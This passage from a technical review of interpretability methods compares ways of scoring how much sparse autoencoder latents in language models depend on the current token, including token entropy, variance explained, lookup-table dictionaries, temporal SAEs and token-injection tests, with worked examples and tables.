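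tdooms called the proposal completely fair and promised to look into a size-matched run. Elsewhere in the discussion, a participant cautioned that a table vector can only be on or off, so it isn't equivalent to a latent that varies in strength. Another difference is that the table receives the token's identity directly, while an ordinary encoder has to infer it from the activation vector. Neither the paper, the project page by Dooms and Wilhelm nor Dooms's collected comments report a result for this test. The claim that the table beats an equal number of ordinary latents therefore still lacks the evidence that would settle it.

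The larger dictionaries give a rough estimate of how many latents the table replaces. Dooms and Wilhelm report that about 25% of the latents in the dictionary with 64 per dimension resemble a row of the table, with cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.9. The share was as high as 66% in smaller dictionaries. A quarter of the larger dictionary's 49,152 latents is about 12,000, far fewer than the table's 50,257 rows, so an ordinary dictionary probably shares latents between similar tokens and has none for many rare ones. The lower limit of 0.4 is loose, however, because the vectors for "cat" and "Cat" generally have a similarity of 0.5 to 0.8 in GPT-2. A latent could therefore match a row without being specific to that row's token.

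### What the table cannot measure

The method evaluates a dictionary rather than an existing latent, because adding a table requires retraining, and the new dictionary has different latents. If an old latent has no counterpart in the new dictionary, the table may have made it redundant, or it may have disappeared by chance, as many latents did when Gerasimov and colleagues changed only the random starting weights. A better way to evaluate an existing latent is to keep the dictionary and calculate the latent's own table of mean activations, which gives $\eta^2$.

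Latents in a tokenized dictionary can also still depend on the current token. The encoder's input is the whole activation vector, including everything that identifies the token, and the table can only replace a contribution that stays the same across contexts. B would probably remain in the dictionary, even though it fires on a single word, and so would the latent for "that" after "shown". Such latents could have a token entropy close to zero.

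One commenter suggested also subtracting the token's row before the encoder, so that the latents would be computed only from what the table had not explained. Dooms and Wilhelm had already trained some dictionaries whose encoders received no token directions, and found them harder to interpret. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when the context fits. Without the token directions, such latents tended not to fire directly on those words. Removing lexical information from the encoder can therefore damage latents that combine a word with its context.

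Words tied to one subject cause the same problem for the table as for $\eta^2$, and training the table jointly does not remove it. The row for "dialysis" can include whatever the model adds to the vector in medical passages, so a latent for medical text has less to contribute on that word.

### Changing what the dictionary learns to reproduce

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change the training objective or the input to make latents less token-specific. Most of their evidence about token dependence is indirect.

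In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) reserve 20% of the latents for high-level information. During training, a penalty pushes these latents to have similar activations at neighbouring positions and different ones in unrelated text. Since neighbouring tokens usually differ, this should favour latents that ignore the current token. In Gemma-2-2B, the dictionary's activations predicted a text's subject better than those of ordinary SAEs, and predicted the current token's part of speech almost as well. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, when the penalty compared each position with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy rose by 0.11 at identifying which passage a token came from and fell by 0.10 at identifying its part of speech. This fits a shift from token information to context, but part of speech is only a rough substitute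 for token identity.

Bhalla and colleagues also measured the largest jump in each latent's activation between neighbouring positions, relative to the change in the model's own vector. In the Pythia model, the average was 0.09 for the high-level latents and 0.17 for the rest. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of SAE on that model and found the opposite, with 0.18 for the high-level latents and 0.11 for the rest. Their results for Gemma-2-2B agreed with the original ones, at 0.10 and 0.15. The penalty therefore does not always make activations steadier.

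An independent comparison by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, was also unfavourable. They grouped the positions in a model's mathematical reasoning by their high-level temporal latents. The groups switched at seemingly arbitrary positions and mostly followed individual tokens or words, as they did for an ordinary SAE. They judged this mainly by inspecting example texts, and they used the comparison to promote a rival method.

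Luo and colleagues' own design lets each latent carry its activation forward. If $a_t$ is the activation that the encoder produces at position $t$, the decoder receives

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, a_t,$$

where training chooses a separate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each latent. Most latents ended up with a low $\lambda$, so they stay close to the current position. Examples of these often responded to letters, fragments of words or grammatical patterns, and latents with low $\lambda$ fired unusually often on nouns. Latents with high $\lambda$ fired more often on punctuation and conjunctions, while their carried-forward values followed the subject of the text.

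Any token score for these latents depends on whether it uses $a_t$ or $h_t$. Suppose a latent fires only on commas in medical text and has a $\lambda$ of 0.9. The entropy of $a_t$ is zero, because every activation falls on a comma. But only a tenth of each activation enters $h_t$ at the comma, and the rest of its effect falls on the following words, so the entropy of $h_t$ is high. The carried-forward value $h_t$ depends less on the current token by construction, even if the encoder has learned a latent for one punctuation mark.

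*Priors in time* splits each activation vector into a component that the earlier text predicts and a component that it does not. Information about an unexpected token should end up in the second component. A lookup table instead separates the part of the vector that the current token predicts from the remainder.

Another approach is to average the activation vectors over a passage before encoding them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages over a whole turn of a conversation. In one of its examples, an ordinary SAE found only the outline structure and lexical latents. The most direct evidence in this group comes from *Beyond Token Scale*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They drew 1,000 latents at random from a dictionary trained to reconstruct chunk averages and 1,000 from an ordinary one,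 then counted those whose strongest examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The share was 34.8% for the chunk-average dictionary and 17.2% for the ordinary one.

Wang and colleagues also looked for latents that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. After they removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the best latent from the chunk dictionary still detected 66% of the passages, while the best latents from the ordinary and temporal dictionaries detected less than 5%. This is good evidence that the chunk latent does not depend on those words. Stray cue words also have little effect on it, but this is less surprising because one "wait" contributes less than 1% of the average over 128 tokens. A chunk latent has a single activation for the whole passage and therefore no current token, so applying scores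 based on the current token requires first deciding how to assign that activation to positions.

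## Where the scores disagree and what each disagreement shows

The scores conflict even on the five invented latents, whose behaviour we know exactly. In the table, concentration is the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top three token types. The last row gives the result of the rule that Cho and colleagues use for single-token latents.

| Score | A: every "bank" | B: financial "bank" | C: ten number words | D: medical text | E: strong on "bank", weak in medical text |
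|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1.00 | 0.495 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.956 |
| Firing rate on top token | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Token entropy, counting active positions | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 5.64 | 5.32 |
| Token entropy, weighted by activation | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 5.64 | 2.76 |
| Token entropy, 20 strongest positions | 0 | 0 | 2.98 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Token concentration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
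| Passes the single-token rule | No | No | No | No | No |

All five latents fail the single-token rule because each one's two largest activations are equal, which makes the gap ratio 0. Every other score ranks A as the most lexical latent, sometimes in a tie, and D as the least. These scores differ on B, C and E. Variance explained groups C with A and puts B far below them, while entropy groups B with A and makes C look less lexical. E is close to A on variance explained, close to D when entropy counts active positions, and level with A when entropy uses only the strongest positions.

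### Precision, recall and the swap between B and C

B and C change places because variance explained measures how well the token predicts the latent, while entropy measures how well the latent predicts the token. The difference is easiest to derive for latents that are always either 0 or 1, such as A to D. For each token type $t$, let

$$r_t = \Pr(\text{active} \mid t), \qquad p_t = \Pr(t \mid \text{active}).$$

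If we treat the latent as a detector for the word $t$, its recall is the same-token firing rate $r_t$, the share of the word's occurrences on which it fires. Its precision is $p_t$, the share of its active positions that fall on that word. The $p_t$ values are also the inputs to token entropy.

Let $w_t$ be the word's share of the corpus and $s$ the share of all positions where the latent is active. The latent's total variance is $s(1-s)$, and its between-token variance is $\sum_t w_t r_t^2 - s^2$. Since $w_t r_t$ and $s\,p_t$ are both the share of positions where the token is $t$ and the latent is active, they are equal, and the variance explained becomes

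$$\eta^2 = \frac{R - s}{1 - s}, \qquad R = \sum_t p_t\, r_t.$$

$R$ is the latent's recall, averaged over its active positions. The rest of the formula corrects for chance, because a latent that doesn't depend on the token still fires on a share $s$ of every word's occurrences.

Entropy is an average over the same positions, but of precision:

$$2^{-H} = \prod_t p_t^{\,p_t}$$

This is the geometric mean of $p_t$ over the active positions.

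| Latent | Average recall $R$ | Variance explained | Average precision $2^{-H}$ | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.495 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 5.64 |

C is always active when the current token is "seven", but it is also active on nine other words. B is active only on "bank", and on only half of that word's occurrences.

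A score for one word at a time requires both precision and recall. For the yes-or-no label "the token is $t$", the variance explained is

$$\frac{r_t - s}{1 - s} \cdot \frac{p_t - w_t}{1 - w_t},$$

which is recall times precision, each corrected for chance. For the top token this gives 1.00 for A, 0.495 for B and 0.08 for C. Comparing it with the variance that all token types explain together therefore distinguishes the three. The two values are both high for A, equal but lower for B, and far apart for C.

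Sun and colleagues describe real latents that probably resemble C on a much larger scale. These latents are active on more than 10% of positions, and their activation is related to the token's part of speech. A word usually determines its part of speech, so the variance explained by token identity should be high. The entropy should be high too, because they fire on a large part of the vocabulary.

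### The same information, written in two ways

Mutual information also shows the two directions of prediction. Let $T$ be the current token and $F$ be whether the latent is active. Their mutual information is

$$I(F;T) = H(F) - H(F \mid T) = H(T) - H(T \mid F).$$

The first form is how much knowing the token reduces our uncertainty about the latent. The second is how much knowing whether the latent is active reduces our uncertainty about the token. Both always equal the amount of information the token and latent share, so the scores disagree because they compare that amount with different quantities and include different positions.

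Dividing $I$ by $H(F)$ gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the latent that the token removes, which is the closest counterpart to variance explained.

| Latent | $H(F)$, bits | $H(F \mid T)$, bits | $I(F;T)$, bits | $I / H(F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.081 | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.064 | 0.12 |

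Token entropy is only one part of the second form. $H(T \mid F)$ averages the entropy of the tokens at active positions with the entropy of those at inactive positions, which make up 98% of the average for A. Token entropy leaves out the inactive positions, including B's ten missed occurrences of "bank".

Mutual information itself is a poor substitute for either score. C has five times as much as A only because C is active more often, so there is more uncertainty to remove.

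### Why E moves so far

E's scores conflict for a different reason. Its 20 strong activations on "bank" weigh heavily in the variance explained, which is 0.956, but they count the same as weak ones if we record only whether E is active. By that measure, the token removes just 12% of the uncertainty. Both measures use the token to predict the latent, so the direction of prediction can't explain the difference.

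Removing "bank" from the corpus lowers E's variance explained from 0.956 to 0, because E is active on 2 of every 20 occurrences of each word in the remaining 980 positions. No single number can describe both parts of E, so it is better to report the score with and without the latent's top token, along with the share of active positions that fall on that token, which is 17% for E.

The choice of weights also determines whether C or E has the lower entropy. C does if every active position counts equally, and E does if stronger activations count for more.

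### One latent or ten thousand

Published results for real dictionaries can differ by much more. Dooms and Wilhelm studied the same public dictionaries for GPT-2 Small as Cho and colleagues. These dictionaries have 24,576 latents per layer.

| | Estimate based mainly on isolated tokens | Single-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| Layers studied | Layer 8 | All 12 |
| What counts | Latents that mainly reconstruct common single tokens | Latents for one whole word and its variants |
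| Published result | 35–45% | 364 latents, or 1.48% |
| Share of the latents studied | 35–45% | 0.12% |
| Number in layer 8 | About 8,600 to 11,100 | 1 |

The published percentages differ by a factor of 24 to 30, or roughly 300 with the corrected share of 0.12%. The gap is even wider within layer 8. Of the 364 latents, 91% are in layer 0 and only one is in layer 8, where Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate implies about ten thousand.

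At layer 0, the rule's count is a poor measure of dependence on context. These dictionaries read the residual stream before the numbered layer runs, so at layer 0 their input is only the token's embedding plus a position vector, before any attention head has added information from other tokens. Every latent in that dictionary must therefore depend only on the current token and its position, yet the rule selects just 1.35% of them. Cho and colleagues put the other 98.65% in a group they call polysemantic, but these latents can fail the rule only because of how their activation is distributed over tokens and positions.

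For layer 8, Dooms and Wilhelm's hand-written labels help identify which part of the rule matters. They attributed nine of the first 21 latents to single tokens. Three of these tokens, "L", "Ste" and "Pier", could be parts of longer words, and one is an unusual character. The other five are "in", "recipe", "told", "example" and "With". The rule found only one latent in the whole layer, so it must have rejected at least four of these five. The most likely cause is the gap ratio, which rejects steady word latents like A. The complete-word requirement is unlikely to be the main reason, because all five are ordinary words. Purity is also unlikely, because a latent for "told" should have "told" in most of its strongest examples.

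The gap ratio might also explain why two papers disagree about word frequency. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common ones share latents with tokens of similar meaning. Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents in layer 0 tend to respond to words of middling frequency. The 1,000 most common tokens account for 5.7% of these latents, compared with 20.4% of the other latents. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model can rely more on context for very common words. But a common word occurs more often, so its two largest activations are more likely to be nearly equal, and its latent is more likely to fail the gap test. Repeating the count with equal samples of each word would show how much of the pattern comes from the gap test.

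The two estimates also differ in whether they require exclusivity. Dooms and Wilhelm looked for tokens that are sufficient to activate a latent, even if the latent also fires on many others. Their figure is the better guide to how many latents in layer 8 respond to common tokens, though it includes latents that respond to several. The count of 364 is a lower bound on the number of whole-word latents, and the true number is probably much higher.

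### Concentration rises while the effect of injection falls

Ma and colleagues measured token concentration and the effect of token injection on the same latents, in 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Both measures are meant to show how much a latent relies on particular tokens, so they should rise and fall together. The table compares s1K, a dataset of mathematics problems, with General Inquiry, a dataset of general questions. The last two columns give the number of latents, out of 100, with an injection effect of at least 0.8.

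| Model and layer | Mean concentration, s1K | Mean concentration, General Inquiry | Strongly token-driven, s1K | Strongly token-driven, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 0.529 | 0.641 | 54 | 47 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 0.461 | 0.622 | 23 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 0.521 | 0.714 | 38 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 0.402 | 0.639 | 58 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 0.539 | 0.690 | 63 | 47 |
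| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 0.528 | 0.674 | 66 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 0.569 | 0.687 | 46 | 25 |

Concentration is higher on General Inquiry than on s1K in all seven rows, but the number of strongly token-driven latents is lower in six. The average effect size also falls in those six rows, so the 0.8 cutoff doesn't explain the drop. The count also falls from 37 to 26 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has no published concentration figures.

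Ma and colleagues do not correlate the two measures, but the figures in the table give a rank correlation of −0.29 across the 14 combinations. With so few combinations, the correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.54 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and the combinations are not independent, since several come from the same model. The correlation is 0.21 within s1K and −0.19 within General Inquiry. The figures give no good evidence of a relationship in either direction, and most of the overall negative correlation comes from the difference between the datasets.

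One possible cause is the text, because concentration on 30 token types depends on how many types the corpus has. Doubling the invented vocabulary to 100 equally common types would lower latent D's concentration from 0.60 to 0.30. If General Inquiry uses a narrower vocabulary than s1K, every latent's concentration could be higher there without any change in how the latents work. Shuffling each latent's activations within each dataset and recomputing the concentration would test this.

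The latents also differ between datasets because Ma and colleagues chose the 100 candidates separately for each one. In the six Gemma comparisons, only 11 to 32 latents appear in both lists, so most of the change from one dataset to the other is a change of latents. Comparing only the shared latents would be fairer, though 11 is a small sample.

The injection test also uses only the highest activation in each passage, so it can miss a latent whose word is already common in the web text. If a latent always fires at the same strength, the effect drops below 0.8 once the word is in more than 76% of the passages. Few of the selected candidates can be that common, so this probably explains little of the pattern. Because the test uses the maximum, a latent can also count as token-driven by responding just once per passage, however widely its activity spreads over the vocabulary.

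The two measures can disagree even without these problems. Concentration measures how much of the latent's activity falls on a few words, which makes it close to precision. Injection is closer to recall, because it tests whether the words turn the latent on. A latent like B has high concentration but responds weakly to injection if the surrounding text rarely gives the word the right sense. A latent that responds equally to 100 words has low concentration but responds strongly to any of them.

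General Inquiry does contain latents that resemble B. One of them, which injection failed to activate, responds to words such as "effectively" and "thoroughly" in first-person accounts of a procedure, where "I" occurs with "first" or "next". The topic doesn't matter, since the latent also fired on a made-up passage about filtering a colony's water supply. If such latents are more common among the General Inquiry candidates, concentration should rise and injection effects should fall, as they do in the table. The published averages cannot confirm this explanation because they don't show whether the latents with high concentration are the ones that injection fails to activate. Ma and colleagues have released their code, so it should be possible to calculate and compare both scores for each latent.

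### Several scores for the same latents

Other studies compare several scores for the same latents. For example, Cho and colleagues calculated the share of activation on the top token, the kurtosis and the entropy for both their single-token latents and their other latents. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the others.

| Measure | Single-token latents | Other latents |
|---|---|---|
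| Share on top token | 92% | 34% |
| Kurtosis | 2.65 | −0.08 |
| Entropy | 2.23 | 2.28 |

The entropies are almost equal, which is surprising because a latent with 92% of its activation on one word should have an entropy close to zero. The calculation probably treats each entry in a latent's list as a separate outcome, even when several entries are the same word. Cho and colleagues plot how activation declines over the ten strongest entries, from 1 to about 0.3 for single-token latents and from 1 to about 0.65 for the others. If the decline is a straight line, the entropy over ten separate entries is 2.24 nats for single-token latents and 2.29 for the others, out of a maximum of 2.30. These are almost exactly the published values. This entropy therefore measures how even the ten activations are, and it would stay the same if all ten entries were different words. Adding up the activation for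 each word before computing the entropy would remove the conflict.

The kurtosis result is also inconclusive. The rule selects latents whose largest activation stands out, so their activation distributions are bound to be more sharply peaked, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

Liu and Deng made a broader comparison, but their scores concern the tokens that a latent promotes as the next word. They designed 23 candidate scores and kept three for their test, which cover spelling, embeddings and concentration on a few tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlations between these three ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Squaring these values suggests that any two share only about 28% to 48% of their variation in rank, although all three are meant to identify latents with a clear lexical effect. Liu and Deng chose these three partly because they were not too similar, so a random pair of scores might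 agree more closely.

Isolated tokens and ordinary text also give conflicting results for many latents. For 26% of latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that at least one isolated token activated the latent, but none of those tokens matched what activated it in longer text. The isolated-token test suggests that these latents are lexical, but their activations in longer text don't support that.

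Incomplete scans can produce the opposite conflict. Liu and colleagues first tested their "Despite" latent on a random sample of 50,000 tokens after that word. Only four activated it, compared with 39 in the full scan, and the highest activation was 7.75 instead of 9.75. A sample of 1,000 tokens would have had about an 86% chance of missing all 39, in which case the latent would have seemed not to respond to any token in that frame.

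Two latents can also have the same entropy and still differ in kind. The stable and unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues compared overlap in entropy, but GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 0.88 accuracy from the latents' automatic descriptions alone.

None of these studies reports both token entropy and the variance explained by token identity for the same latents, so it is still unknown how often real latents resemble B or C. Both scores can be computed in one pass through the same text.

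### Vocabulary and duration as separate properties

Some researchers already treat the range of words and the length of a response as separate properties. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built a benchmark for methods that rewrite text to activate a chosen latent. They picked 205 latents by hand from dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and ranked them as low, medium or high on each of three properties:

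- Activation density is the share of tokens that activate the latent.
- Vocabulary diversity runs from latents that fire on a single word to latents that fire on many related concepts.
- Locality separates latents that activate sharply on single tokens from "global" ones whose activation can extend over a paragraph, such as a latent for text in French.

Graham and colleagues found at least two latents for each of the 27 combinations, so the properties can vary separately. This doesn't show how common each combination is, because they looked for examples of every one.

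Vocabulary diversity corresponds roughly to token entropy, but locality differs from both entropy and variance explained. The latent that fires on whatever token follows "sorry" is local, because it responds to one position at a time. It has high entropy and low variance explained, because its activation hardly depends on which token is at that position. A short burst of activation is therefore not evidence that a latent is lexical.

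The benchmark results also cast doubt on scores that use only a latent's strongest examples from a corpus. The main search method replaces tokens step by step, keeping changes that raise the activation without making the text too unnatural. Its standard version produced a higher activation than the strongest corpus example for 95% of the latents. One latent seemed from its corpus examples to respond to recent celebrities, but the search found stronger responses to famous people from the past. An entropy based on those corpus examples would make the latent look narrower than it is. But the search looks for extreme inputs, so it doesn't show what usually activates a latent.

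All the scores can also indicate that a latent is contextual without showing which context it responds to. Sun and colleagues describe latents that stay active over long stretches of text but follow a different subject in each text. One pair of latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, they amplified each latent and asked a language model which of the two subjects the resulting text matched. For the 11 pairs they list, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53–80% when they came from other passages. Such a latent could score like D on every measure, but it would be wrong to label it "medical text".

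### Choosing the next test

Some conflicts disappear when both scores are recomputed for the same latent and layer, on the same text, with the same threshold for "active" and the same rule for merging spellings. This check is worth doing before interpreting a conflict. The table lists the most likely explanations for conflicts that remain, and a test that would help decide between them.

| One result | Conflicting result | Likely kind of latent | Next test |
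|---|---|---|---|
| High variance explained | High token entropy | Responds to a set of words, like C, or to a subject with its own vocabulary | Put the words into text about other subjects |
| Low token entropy | Low or middling variance explained | Responds to one word in some contexts, like B | Measure the firing rate for each sense and each preceding word |
| High variance explained | Token predicts poorly whether the latent is active | Strong on a few words and weakly contextual elsewhere, like E | Recompute the score without the top token |
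| Low entropy on the strongest examples | High entropy over all active positions | Like E, or a word latent with many stray weak activations | Raise the threshold and read a sample of weak activations |
| Low entropy and a high firing rate on one word | Fails the single-token rule | Responds to its word at a steady strength, like A | Compare the top activation with the strongest one on a different word |
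| Fires on an isolated token | Rarely fires on that token in text | Responds to the start of a text or to the word's default sense | Add unrelated text before the token, then vary the sense |
| No isolated token activates it | Low token entropy in text | Needs a certain word or phrase before its token | Restore the context one token at a time |
| High token concentration | Weak response to injection | Like B, or responds to a word already common in the test passages | Record the activation on the inserted word itself |
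| Low token concentration | Strong response to injection | Responds to many words, or to a subject that the inserted words suggest | Check whether it also fires on the ordinary words that follow |
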